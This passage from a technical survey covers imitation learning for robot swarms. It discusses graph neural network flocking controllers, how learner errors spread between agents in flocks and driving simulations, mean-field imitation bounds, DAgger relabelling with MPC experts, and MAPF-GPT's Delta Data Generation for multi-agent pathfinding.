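The advantage is still large. With 100 agents and steps of 0.01 seconds, the velocity term would remove every velocity difference in one step if accelerations had no limit. The obvious local controller uses the same formula but sums only over neighbours. For two agents with no other neighbours, it reduces their velocity difference at a rate of 2 per second. If they are separating at 3 m/s, they drift another 1.5 m apart before they stop separating, which takes them out of range even without the repulsion.

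The learner uses delayed aggregation. Each agent computes six numbers from its neighbours: the sum of the velocity differences and two weighted sums of relative positions, which supply the terms in the gradient of $U$. Call this vector $x_i(k)$ at time step $k$. The agent then combines what its neighbours sent one step earlier:

$$y_i^{(0)}(k) = x_i(k), \qquad y_i^{(h)}(k) = \sum_{j} s_{ij}(k)\, y_j^{(h-1)}(k-1),$$

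where the sum runs over the agent and its current neighbours, and the weights $s_{ij}$ describe the communication links. The vector $y_i^{(h)}$ thus contains a summary of conditions $h$ links away, $h$ steps ago. With $K$ such vectors the network has $6K$ inputs, however large the flock is, and agents forward summaries instead of lists of everyone's states. The delay hardly matters here, since an agent flying at 3 m/s covers only 3 cm per step.

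Tolstaya and colleagues trained the network on 400 runs of 200 steps with 100 agents, using DAgger to include states that the learner reached. They scored each controller on 20 test runs by how much the agents' velocities varied over a run, with less variation being better. With $K = 1$, the network receives only the information that the local controller uses, and the variation was about ten times that of networks with $K = 2$ to $4$. The networks with more relayed information kept the flock together where the local controller let it scatter. With a radius of 1 m, those with $K = 3$ and $4$ did much better than every other controller except the centralized expert, but with a radius of 4 m, the local controller beat all the learned ones.

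The trained networks also worked on flocks of 150 agents. In another test, Tolstaya and colleagues added two leaders that kept a constant velocity, although the training flocks had no leaders. The networks with $K = 3$ and $4$ again did best, as one would expect when information about a leader has to pass through several agents.

Relayed information is less useful when it arrives late. Tolstaya and colleagues also simulated up to 50 quadrotors that received commands about every 0.12 seconds. At 3 m/s, a drone travels more than a metre during three exchanges, compared with 9 cm in the point-mass simulation. The $K = 4$ network was the best learned controller when trained in the quadrotor simulator, but it did worse when trained on point masses. Tolstaya and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the ideal dynamics. With $K = 1$ or $2$, the choice of training simulator made little difference.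 *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026) therefore limits each robot to messages from at most two neighbours and a single hop, partly to make the network less sensitive to delay.

Once the links between two groups are gone, adding hops cannot carry information between them. In both simulators, small groups sometimes moved too fast and escaped from the rest. Each group went on flocking internally but stayed permanently out of range, much like the two separate Vs in the impossibility result. Tolstaya and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a hard constraint keeping the flock connected. Their expert would match the velocities of the two groups and stop them separating, but it would not bring them back together, as the MPC in *Neural Flocking* would, because $U$ is flat at long range.

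### Adding a memory

An agent can also learn about what it cannot see by watching its neighbours over time. If a neighbour brakes for no visible reason, it may be reacting to something further ahead. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network*, combine delayed information from distant agents with a short history of the immediate neighbours. Their expert adds obstacle avoidance and a virtual leader to the formula above. They trained on 20 robots and ran 20 trials at each flock size.

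| Information used | Action error, 20 robots | Action error, 50 robots | Velocity variance, 50 robots | Distance to leader, 50 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate neighbours, no longer history | 3.03 | 6.90 | 0.89 | 21.6 |
| Up to three hops | 2.83 | 5.43 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Three steps of neighbours' history | 2.11 | 4.90 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.71 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Centralized expert | – | – | 0.00 | 1.4 |

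At the training size, history reduced the action error more than extra hops did, and using both reduced it most. The network with both also completed all 20 trials without a collision, compared with 17 for the network limited to immediate neighbours. With 50 robots, history alone did as well as both together, so there is little evidence that the extra hops still helped at that size.

The combined network's action error nearly tripled between 20 and 50 robots, but the flock still aligned almost perfectly. The expert's velocity term is a sum over all robots, so the same velocity difference produces a stronger correction in a larger flock. Divided by the number of robots, the error rises only from 0.086 to 0.100. Much of the extra error may therefore be in the strength of the acceleration rather than its direction, and a flock tolerates errors in strength well.

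These tests leave out part of the problem because every robot knows the virtual leader's path in advance. The path gives the group a common heading and a place to return to, which the escaped groups in Tolstaya and colleagues' work did not have. Chen and colleagues also flew the system on real drones, but on six at most.

### When agents must make the same choice

Even agents that see everything can fail if the expert solves the same situation in more than one way. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, separate this problem from missing information. Let $A_i$ be the expert's action for agent $i$, $X_i$ the information that the agent has when it acts, and $X_{-i}$ what the others have. If every agent samples its own action, the smallest achievable distance from the expert's joint behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

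$$\mathrm{TC}(A \mid X) + \sum_{i} I(A_i;\, X_{-i} \mid X_i).$$

Each term in the sum measures how much the other agents' information would reveal about agent $i$'s correct action beyond what agent $i$'s own information reveals. Better messages can reduce these terms. The total correlation, $\mathrm{TC}$, measures how strongly the expert's actions still depend on one another given all the agents' information.

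When two agents must swap places through a corridor one cell wide, an expert might send either one first, with equal probability, while the other waits. Each learner correctly learns to go half the time. But if they choose independently, they both go and collide in a quarter of cases, and both wait in another quarter. Testing each agent's actions separately would not detect an error.

Vyaltsev and colleagues trained three existing kinds of network on this corridor, and about 50% of the networks' joint actions were valid. In the researchers' own method, agents exchange tentative choices and revise them over several rounds before moving, which raised the share to 94.8% with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve. The messages work because they carry the agents' random choices as well as facts about their surroundings.

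The agents in *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) do not exchange messages. Each agent samples a plan from its own diffusion policy, carries out the first part, observes where the others have moved, and samples again. If an agent moves left early on, a partner can therefore infer which plan it has chosen.

In the main simulated test, two agents swap places around a central obstacle, and the demonstrations contain six ways of doing it. Ordinary cloning averaged them and hit the obstacle in 98 of 100 runs. A diffusion policy that observed only the agent's own position hit the obstacle once, but the agents collided with each other in 52 runs. Under the full method, in which each agent also observed its partner, the agents collided in 12 runs and hit the obstacle in 3. Sampling therefore solved the averaging problem, and most of the improvement in coordination came from observing the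 partner. Both agents' positions were visible throughout, so the test shows little about what happens when important agents are hidden.

The method also worked on two robot arms that had to lift a pot together and both pass an obstacle on the same side. In simulation it succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, while the other methods never succeeded. On real arms carrying a basket, it succeeded in 19 of 20 after only 16 demonstrations. The arms sometimes set off in opposite directions and agreed only after replanning. The slightly flexible basket absorbed the disagreement, but two fast drones may not have time to replan. Dong and colleagues report that the method can still fail in highly symmetric settings, where agents pick incompatible plans or stall. They tested it with at most three agents, and it trains a separate network for each, so it cannot simply be copied to a larger team.

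Another option is to change the expert. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) repeatedly pulls a centralized guide back towards behaviour that independent agents can reproduce, so that it does not rely on coordination they cannot achieve. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalizes a teacher for actions that its student fails to match. Both methods train the expert by reinforcement learning, but an MPC could follow the same principle. If its cost function slightly favoured passing on the right, every demonstration of a head-on meeting would show the same manoeuvre. The expert would sometimes take a longer path, but the learners would no longer have to guess which way the other agent will turn.

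## How errors spread between agents

When one agent in a flock turns late, its neighbours receive unfamiliar inputs even though they have made no mistake. Their responses may then be slightly wrong, which changes what their own neighbours observe. The error can spread through the group this way and return to the agent that started it.

### A linear example

Let $\Delta_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s distance, along one coordinate, from where the expert would have taken it after $t$ steps. Suppose that

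$$\Delta_i(t+1) = 0.6\,\Delta_i(t) + 0.35\,\bar\Delta_i(t) + e,$$

where $\bar\Delta_i(t)$ is the average deviation of the agent's neighbours and $e$ is the new error that the learner adds at each step. The agent removes 40% of its own deviation per step, but it also follows its neighbours part of the way when they go off course.

First, put the learner on one agent and keep all the others on the expert's path. The neighbours' average is then zero, and the agent's deviation settles at

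$$\frac{e}{1-0.6} = 2.5\,e.$$

Now run the learner on every agent. If they all add the same error, they all deviate equally, so the neighbours' average equals the agent's own deviation. It settles at

$$\frac{e}{1-0.6-0.35} = 20\,e.$$

An agent ends up eight times as far off course when its neighbours also run the network as when it alone does, even though the network and its action error are the same in both cases.

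If the coupling is 0.45 instead of 0.35, a shared deviation grows by 5% per step and reaches about $2{,}600\,e$ after 100 steps. The test with one learner still gives $2.5\,e$, because neighbours that stay on course add no deviation through the coupling. So a learner that is stable on its own, as defined in the section on stability, can still be part of an unstable group. Testing with a few more learners may not reveal this either. If the learner runs on 80% of each agent's neighbours, the deviation settles at $25\,e$, and it diverges only when the share exceeds eight ninths.

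An identical error in every agent is an unfavourable case. When errors are independent, some agents drift left while others drift right, and their effects on a common neighbour partly cancel. The deviations below are for fifteen agents that each observe all the others, with the coupling at 0.35 and errors of typical size $e$.

| Agents running the learner | Error | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
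| One, with the others on course | Constant | $2.5\,e$ |
| All | The same constant for every agent | $20\,e$ |
| All | A different random constant for each agent | $5.6\,e$ |
| All | A new random value for each agent at each step | $1.4\,e$ |

Each step multiplies the group's average deviation by 0.95 but the differences between agents by only 0.575. Independent errors mostly produce differences, since the average of fifteen such errors is typically about a quarter the size of a single error. In the group with a coupling of 0.45, however, the average deviation still grows by 5% per step, so starting at a quarter of the size means it reaches any given size only about 28 steps later.

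Copies of one network are likely to share errors because they respond identically to identical observations. In a flock, the same error can push agents in different directions. If the network steers agents inwards too weakly, those on the left edge drift left and those on the right edge drift right, so the flock spreads out. If all the agents drifted in the same direction, the basic flocking cost would not change, but the flock could still hit an obstacle.

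### Driving policies trained alone and run together

Driving simulators offer the most direct evidence, because researchers can have a policy control one car in recorded traffic or every car at once. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) trained policies on 45 minutes of recorded driving from each of two American highways. They used adversarial imitation, so training also took place in the simulator. In one version, the policy controlled a single car while the others replayed their recorded paths. In the other, copies of a shared policy controlled a growing number of cars, up to 100.

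Each version then drove 100 cars at once for 20 seconds. The policy trained on a single car collided, braked hard and left the road more often, and its distance from the recorded human paths grew quickly towards the end of the run. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also varied the number of cars under the policy's control. As it rose, the single-car policy deteriorated rapidly and the shared one much more slowly. Some increase in distance from the recordings is unavoidable, since even a perfectly human driver would take a different path among different neighbours. But this applies to both policies, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Ordinary policy-induced shift is also an unlikely explanation, because the single-car policy's training among recorded cars had already exposed it to the results of its own mistakes, though not to neighbours that made mistakes too.

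More recent results are less clear. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026) tested SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic, on 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. They counted collisions when SMART drove one car while the others replayed their recorded movements, and when it drove every car.

| Human driving used for training | Collisions, one car (%) | Collisions, all cars (%) |
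|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32.0 | 11.9 |
| 30 minutes | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 hours | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| 30 hours | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| 52 days | 4.4 | 6.1 |

With the most data, collisions were more frequent when SMART drove every car, as the linear example would suggest. With three hours of data or less, they were less frequent. Cornelisse and colleagues describe a wider gap for the largest dataset, 6% against 1.6%, but the lower figure counts only collisions that SMART caused. SMART also left the road far more often when it drove all the cars, in 53.5% of cases against 1.1%. The rate was similar with only ten minutes of data, at 55.8%, so it hardly depends on how well SMART imitates and probably has a cause other than errors passing between cars.

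The reversal probably comes from the replayed cars, which follow their recorded paths whatever happens and can run into a car that has slowed down or changed lanes. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment for driving software, measures this effect in 656 pairs of runs. Replayed traffic led to 195 collisions that were not the tested software's fault, compared with 9 when the other cars could react. Collisions that were the software's fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. Testing among replayed agents therefore adds collisions because those agents never give way, but it also hides the coupling because they don't follow the learner's mistakes.

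Researchers have also looked for the effect by changing which cars a policy trains with. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained against replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of runs among replayed cars and in 0.8–1.2% when they drove every car. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), policies that trained by driving all the cars did better in every test, even among recorded human drivers. However, *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage from training with up to ten other cars under the same policy, although those versions received twice as many training updates. All three comparisons used reinforcement learning, so they concern the choice of neighbours more than copying an expert.

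*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the setting of learned swarms. Its learner drives from camera images and copies a teacher that receives the exact positions of nearby cars. On a simulated driving benchmark, behaviour cloning scored 18.6. The score was 30.1 when the learner drove one car during training and the teacher labelled the states it reached, and 33.2 when the learner drove every car. The improvement came mainly from the easy and medium scenes, and the score on hard scenes fell from 15.1 to 13.1. Driving every car also yields training examples from every car, so part of the improvement may be due to more data.

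A group of learned controllers can remain stable for a long time. In *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on traffic from a conventional simulator and then let it control every vehicle at an intersection for 40,000 steps, or more than an hour of simulated time. At one intersection its vehicles ran 5 red lights, compared with at least 169 for an earlier learned model. During training, the model's own predictions gradually replaced the recorded states in its input. Vehicles also take their deviations with them when they leave the intersection, which flocking agents can't do. Close encounters between vehicles, where one vehicle's error matters most to another, were still unrealistic.

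### Bounds for very large groups

These interactions are usually too complex to analyze exactly when there are more than a few agents. Mean-field theory simplifies the analysis by assuming infinitely many identical agents. Each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population over possible states, and no single agent can change that distribution.

Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, study imitation in this setting. Their expert is a Nash equilibrium: a policy from which no agent can gain by switching as long as everyone else keeps to it. They judge a learner by the Nash imitation gap, the most that one agent could gain by switching when everyone else runs the learner. The result depends on $L_P$, which measures how strongly an agent's transitions from one state to the next depend on the population. If $L_P = 0$, the behaviour-cloning bound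 is quadratic in the horizon $T$, as for a single agent. Otherwise it is

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \left( T^2 r_{\max} + 2\,(1+L_P)^T\, \frac{L_r + r_{\max}}{L_P^2} \right)\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the action error on the expert's states, $r_{\max}$ limits the reward per step and $L_r$ measures how strongly rewards depend on the population.

An example from the same paper, restated here with robots, illustrates the exponential factor. Each robot is either moving or stuck, and a stuck robot never gets free. A moving robot that takes the expert's action gets stuck with probability 0.1 times the share of robots already stuck, and otherwise keeps moving. A robot that takes the wrong action gets stuck immediately. When all robots follow the expert, none ever gets stuck.

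Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of choosing the wrong action at each step. A single learner among experts has a 4.9% chance of being stuck after 50 steps and a 9.5% chance after 100. If all agents are learners, 57% of them are stuck after 50 steps and more than 99% after 100. Early on, the share of stuck agents grows by about 10% per step, in addition to the new errors. This growth corresponds to the factor $1 + L_P$ in the bound.

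Ramponi and colleagues plot the average time spent stuck as the Nash imitation gap, but by their own definition the gap is much smaller. The average robot loses 7.7 steps out of 50. If it alone switched to the expert's policy, it would recover only about one of them, because the crowd would still block it. For a cooperative swarm, the loss is the more useful number, because a group can do badly even when no member could do much better by changing its policy alone.

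Adversarial imitation trains the learner to visit each state and take each action as often as the expert does. The method's bound depends on how the other agents act when the mismatch is measured during training.

| Error that training makes small | Growth of the bound with $T$ when $L_P > 0$ |
|---|---|
| Action error on the expert's states | Exponential |
| Mismatch for one learner in a population of experts | Exponential |
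| Mismatch when the whole population runs the learner | Quadratic |

The middle row corresponds to training one car in replayed traffic. Measured that way, the mismatch in the robot example would reflect the 4.9% of learners that get stuck after 50 steps, but not the 57%. The last row has a better bound largely because its error is measured in the right conditions, after mistakes have spread. A small action error doesn't guarantee that this mismatch is small, so training has to reduce the mismatch directly. That is harder than ordinary adversarial imitation because every change to the policy also changes the population around it. Ramponi and colleagues left a practical algorithm to future work.

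The population can also affect the expert's decisions. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, add random shocks that hit all the agents at once, as a gust of wind hits a flock. The expert then has to take the current state of the population into account. With $L_E$ for how sharply its choices change with the population, the exponential factor becomes

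$$(1 + L_P + L_E)^T.$$

This version is closer to flocking. Point-mass agents move according to their own accelerations, so $L_P$ is zero apart from collisions, but the expert's accelerations depend heavily on the other agents' positions. When the whole population runs the learner, the bound for adversarial imitation remains quadratic. For behaviour cloning, Lambrecht and Laurière also bound the loss of a single learner in a population of experts by $T^2 r_{\max}\varepsilon$, with no exponential factor. The two behaviour-cloning bounds differ in the same way as the two tests in the linear example.

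These results don't prove that behaviour cloning must fail in a large group, because the exponential ones are upper bounds. Ramponi and colleagues say they don't know whether theirs is tight. In the robot example, their bound is about 52 steps for a run of 50, although no robot can lose more than 49. The factor $1 + L_P + L_E$ is also never below 1, because the analysis ignores corrections that shrink a deviation. Such corrections matter in the linear example, where they outweigh the neighbours' influence at a coupling of 0.35 but not at 0.45. To tell which case applies to a real swarm, engineers would have to measure its response, for instance by displacing several agents together in simulation and checking whether the deviation shrinks.

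### When one agent stops following the learner

So far every agent has followed either the expert or the learner. Tang and colleagues' two-agent game showed that a learner that matches the expert perfectly can still fail when one agent departs from its instructions, because the demonstrations don't contain the right response. Tang and colleagues measure how much an agent could gain by departing under the learner and under the expert, and call the difference the regret gap.

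Behaviour cloning can control the regret gap if the expert visits every state with a frequency of at least $\beta$. The bound is then proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,u\,T}{\beta},$$

where $u$ is again the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards, here even with one agent still departing. The visit frequencies add up to 1, so $1/\beta$ is at least the number of states, which exceeds $10^{18}$ for a fifteen-agent flock even on the two-value grid described earlier.

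Practice in the environment doesn't remove the factor $1/\beta$ from the bound if the learner only matches what the expert normally does. The learner may reach unfamiliar states, but it has no information about how the expert would act there. Tang and colleagues' BLADES method removes the factor by simulating every possible deviation by a single agent, querying the expert in the resulting states and retraining on the answers. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that the number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method is impractical as it stands.

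Freihaut and colleagues replace the requirement to visit every state with a weaker one. For games between two opponents, their behaviour-cloning bound contains a coefficient that compares how often the expert reaches each state with how often play reaches it when one agent deviates in the way that benefits it most. The coefficient is at least 10 if such a deviation makes some state ten times as frequent as in the demonstrations, and infinite if it leads to a state the expert never visits. They prove that this problem is unavoidable without querying the expert, because for any method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the error stays above a fixed level even with unlimited data and known dynamics.

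Methods that query the expert avoid dependence on the coefficient, as *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) also stresses, but they can need many queries. The most practical method of Freihaut and colleagues needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\epsilon^8$ to bring the gap below $\epsilon$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many. According to *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), a later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, reduces this to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the gap takes four times as many.

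Bergerault and colleagues show that cloning is enough when the expert's policy is the best choice for each agent whatever the others do. An agent can then gain at most $2N\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ by departing from the learned policy, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Flocking does not meet this condition, because an agent's best acceleration depends on where its neighbours go. Bergerault and colleagues also show that matching the expert's states but not its actions can fail, even when the agents share a goal and the expert visits every state. In their example, two agents visit each state exactly as often as the experts but combine their actions wrongly, and earn the lowest possible reward throughout. A controller trained only on recorded positions, such as tracks of real birds, could have this problem.

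In a cooperative swarm, no agent has a reason to depart. If every drone runs the learner and works properly, the relevant gap is the ordinary difference in cost. The results on departing agents matter when a drone has a failing motor or outdated software, or when a piloted aircraft or a real bird joins the group. In the linear example with fifteen agents and a coupling of 0.35, suppose a fault holds one agent at a distance $D$ from its course. The faulty agent supplies only a fourteenth of each neighbour's average, but the neighbours also follow one another, so they all settle $D/3$ off course even if they add no errors of their own.

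A faulty drone is also a milder problem than the theory assumes, because the bounds cover the departure that most benefits the departing agent, and a broken motor isn't chosen for its benefit. These measures also hold the other agents' policies fixed, which *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) criticizes because real opponents would adapt. That is less of a concern for drones that don't retrain in flight. Engineers can therefore replace the set of all possible departures with a short list of likely faults, such as a stuck motor or a lost radio link, and run the expert with one faulty agent in the group. If the expert is a centralized MPC, its model must include the fault. Otherwise, it will plan manoeuvres that the faulty drone won't perform and choose the healthy drones' actions to fit them.

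## Asking the expert about states the learner reaches

An MPC expert can compute an action for almost any state, including states it would never have reached itself. Engineers can therefore let the learner steer, record where it goes and ask the expert what it would have done there. This is relabelling, and it supplies the corrections that ordinary demonstrations leave out. In 2011 Ross and colleagues built a training procedure around it called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

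1. Run the expert from the usual starting states, record what it does and train a first learner by behaviour cloning.
2. Start new runs. In round $b$, the expert steers with probability $\beta_b$ at each step, and the learner steers otherwise.
3. For every state on the way, store the action the expert would choose, whichever controller was steering.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new learner on the whole set.
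5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever learner does best in validation.

The expert's labels affect a run only when the expert is steering. While the learner steers, a flock can drift apart even though the expert's labels record the accelerations that would have pulled it together. Setting $\beta_b$ to zero after the first round, so that the learner steers alone, often works best.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the kind of racing game that Bagnell described, adding one lap (about 1,000 images) per round. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track, whereas adding more human laps had not prevented falls. They also trained a learner to play *Super Mario Bros.* by copying a planner with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so the cloned learner's training data had no examples of what to do right next to one, and it often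 got stuck there. DAgger added those positions to the data. Letting the planner control the game part of the time in early rounds helped slightly, raising the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, possibly because the learner otherwise added many near-copies of the same stuck position to the dataset.

In the doorway example, where two robots jam in 10% of runs, 50 runs with the learner in control would produce about five jams. If the expert labels the jammed states with backing one robot out, and the next learner learns to do this, each jam wastes one step instead of 99. The average loss then falls from 9.9 steps per run to 0.1.

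In DAgger, the learner chooses actions during the training runs, but the runs still begin from the same starting states. In the earlier example, the state grows by 5% per step without correction, and the demonstrations all stay at zero. A learner that outputs exactly zero never leaves zero during training, so relabelling adds nothing, and the learner still fails from a start of 0.01. A learner with a constant error of 0.001 drifts to about 2.6 in its first 100 steps, and the expert's labels along the way reveal the missing correction. DAgger therefore addresses policy-induced shift, but it helps with starting-state shift only if the learner's mistakes happen to lead to states similar to the new starting states.

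### The guarantee and its premises

Let $\ell_b(\pi)$ be the training loss of policy $\pi$ averaged over the states from round $b$, and suppose this loss is never smaller than the probability of disagreeing with the expert. After $B$ rounds, the lowest average loss that any single policy could have achieved is

$$e_{\text{best}} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \ell_b(\pi).$$

Each new learner is the best fit to all the data so far. For suitable losses this strategy has "no regret": the learners' average loss, with each learner scored on its own round, exceeds $e_{\text{best}}$ by an amount $\eta_B$ that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The best of the learners is at least as good as their average. If they steer alone, one of them must therefore have an error of at most $e_{\text{best}} + \eta_B$ in the states that it reaches itself. That is the error $e'$ in the earlier bound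 $u\,T\,e'$, so for this learner

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le u\,T\,(e_{\text{best}} + \eta_B).$$

With unlimited runs in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ reduces the contribution of $\eta_B$ to a constant, and the excess cost grows linearly with the horizon. With a fixed number of runs per round, the guarantee of Ross and colleagues requires a number of rounds proportional to $u^2T^2$. For $u = 1$ and $T = 100$ steps, this number is 10,000 times some constant, far more than the 15 rounds the kart needed.

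The bound is useful only if $u$, the largest extra cost of one wrong action, is small, which requires an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of a run, $u$ is of order $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. The flocking expert of Tolstaya and colleagues may not be able to recover, because its labels for a split flock don't show how to reunite it.

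The learner must also be able to represent the labels, or $e_{\text{best}}$ stays large. An agent that can no longer see half the flock, for instance, cannot reproduce an MPC's labels for reuniting the flock. This limitation causes the floor on the bound in Lin and colleagues' *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019), and further rounds do not lower it. Their method treats the agents' separate networks as one large network with disconnected parts, so the original analysis applies to the group, with the error measured on the joint action.

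The no-regret step assumes a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters. The kart's linear controller meets this condition, but neural networks do not, so the theorem is only a guide for them. Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that one of the learned policies is good, and that may not be the last one. The expert's share of the steering must also fall towards zero, because otherwise the data come from states that the learner would not reach alone.

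A learner's accelerations almost never match the expert's exactly, so for a flock $u$ has to be redefined as the extra cost per unit of action error, like the constant $L$ in the bound for behaviour cloning. $L$ depended on what the learner does after an error, but DAgger's constant depends on what the expert would do, so it stays small if the expert damps deviations. The learner's instability still matters because it leads to worse states, but DAgger measures the learner's error in those states and trains it to reduce that error.

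### What labels cost in a group

Tolstaya and colleagues could relabel states with very little computation because their expert is a formula. *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* also trains flocking controllers with DAgger, as a practical substitute for computing the loss over every possible state. An MPC expert instead has to solve a joint optimization for each state. In the 2020 version of *Neural Flocking*, the original 67,000 solutions took about 22 hours, so ten DAgger rounds of the same size would take another nine days. It helps that each solution labels all fifteen agents at once. If the learner steers alone, engineers can also record the runs first and label the states afterwards on many machines in parallel.

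Some methods reduce the number of labels they need from the expert. Running the network takes much less computation than solving the MPC, so these methods can let the learner visit many states but query the expert only where the learner is uncertain, as *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) describes. Another method, STRIDE, selects states by how far the network's trajectory has diverged from the MPC's. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) lists variants of DAgger that call the expert when the learner's confidence drops or when its action differs from the expert's. Comparing actions saves MPC solutions only if a faster method predicts the difference, since measuring it requires the expert's action.

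These savings shrink in a group. Suppose an agent is uncertain in 5% of states. For one robot, selective querying cuts the number of solutions twentyfold. If fifteen agents are uncertain independently of one another, at least one of them is uncertain in

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

of joint states, and every one of those states needs a full joint solution. The saving is then less than twofold, unless the engineers wait until several agents are uncertain at once.

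A learner can also bring the group into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Suppose two agents in the 2019 flocking problem are 3 units apart and approach each other head-on at a relative speed of 3. Each can accelerate by at most 1.5, so even with full braking they come within 1.5 units of each other, which violates the minimum separation of 2. Swerving does not prevent this either. An MPC with hard constraints has no solution in such a state. Pfrommer and colleagues define their MPC expert for feasible states, and assume that each of these has a single best plan. Dropping the infeasible states from the data would leave the learner without labels where it may need them most. If violations are penalized instead, as in *Neural Flocking*, the solver can always return a plan, but in such states the label is only the least bad response to a violation and carries none of the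 usual MPC guarantees.

Successive expert solutions can also contradict one another. When the expert flies two agents towards each other, its first swerve breaks the tie between left and right, and later solutions usually continue in the same direction. In a DAgger run the learner steers, and if it flies straight on, the tie persists and the expert may choose left in one state and right in the next. Training on squared error averages these labels to "straight on", so the next learner returns to the same states. A diffusion policy like that of Dong and colleagues could keep left and right swerves separate, although they trained theirs on a fixed set of demonstrations. Another remedy is to store several consecutive steps of each solution, so that those labels at least follow a single plan.

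### Pathfinding with MAPF-GPT

Researchers have tried that remedy in multi-agent pathfinding. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) trained *MAPF-GPT*, a shared network, purely by behaviour cloning. Each agent observes an 11-by-11 patch of the grid, including the positions, goals and last five moves of up to 13 agents, counting itself. It chooses its move without communicating with the others.

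The expert is a version of LaCAM, a centralized search that finds a first solution quickly and improves it until time runs out. It had ten seconds for each of 3.75 million problems with 16 to 32 agents, or up to 434 days of solver time in total, and produced a billion pairs of observations and actions. When several pairs had identical observations, Andreychuk and colleagues kept one at random. This removes direct contradictions, but it doesn't ensure that the labels for two agents facing each other in a corridor come from the same plan.

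The position paper *The Holy Grail of Multi-Robot Planning* (2021) recommended calling the expert during training to resolve hard cases. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues developed a selective way to do this for MAPF-GPT in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025). They call the method Delta Data Generation (DDG) and the resulting model MAPF-GPT-DDG.

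DDG looks for the point in a run where the learner makes the group's remaining task longer:

1. Create a new problem with 32 agents and let the learner run on it.
2. Take every 16th state of the run and solve the rest of the problem from there, with a limit of two seconds. Call the solution's cost, which adds up the agents' arrival times, $c_i$ for the $i$-th of these states.
3. Compute $\delta_i = c_{i+1} - c_i$ and find the state where it is largest.
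4. If that $\delta_i$ exceeds 3, solve again from state $i$ with a limit of ten seconds.
5. Store the observations and actions of all agents along the first 32 steps of the better solution.

Suppose 20 agents each need 20 more steps, for a remaining cost of 400. Sixteen good steps would cut it to 80, so $\delta_i$ would be $-320$. If the agents instead block a corridor and the cost rises to 410, $\delta_i$ is 10 and the state qualifies. The better solution starts from the state before the cost rises, so it shows how to get through the difficult passage without that increase. The learner reached only the first state in this solution. The other stored states lie on the expert's path from there, so DDG is a cross between DAgger and new demonstrations from hard starting states. A simpler, related method is to retrain from starts that ended in failure.

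The researchers fine-tuned the smallest version of MAPF-GPT, which has 2 million parameters. In each round, they collected 409,600 new pairs and then trained the network for 1,000 iterations. A quarter of every batch came from the new data and the rest from the original dataset, to preserve what the network had learned. The whole process took 340,000 iterations, or 77 hours on four H100 processors.

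On maze and warehouse maps, the fine-tuned model solved clearly more problems than the 85-million-parameter version of MAPF-GPT, which took three times as many GPU-hours to train. The two did about equally well on city maps and maps with random obstacles. Neither model had trained on warehouse or city maps. SCRIMP, a solver whose agents communicate, did better than both on the warehouse maps.

MAPF-GPT-DDG also handled far larger groups than it had trained on. On an empty map of 2,048 by 2,048 cells, it brought every agent to its goal in tests with up to 524,288 agents, and 99.9% of agents in a test with 1,048,576. Goals were at most 64 cells from the starts. In the largest test, agents occupied a quarter of the cells, so each would have about 30 others in its patch on average, well over the number its input can describe. However, the map has no walls, so it lacks the narrow passages that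 make mazes hard.

### Why plain DAgger did worse than no relabelling

Andreychuk and colleagues also continued the training of the 2-million-parameter model in three ways: on the original data alone, with DAgger and with DDG. On mazes with 32 to 64 agents, DDG reached success rates that neither of the others did. Plain DAgger came last, behind continued training on the original data. The data from each method differed in several ways:

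| | Original data | DAgger | DDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where solutions start | Random problems | States the learner reached | A learner's state just before the cost jumps |
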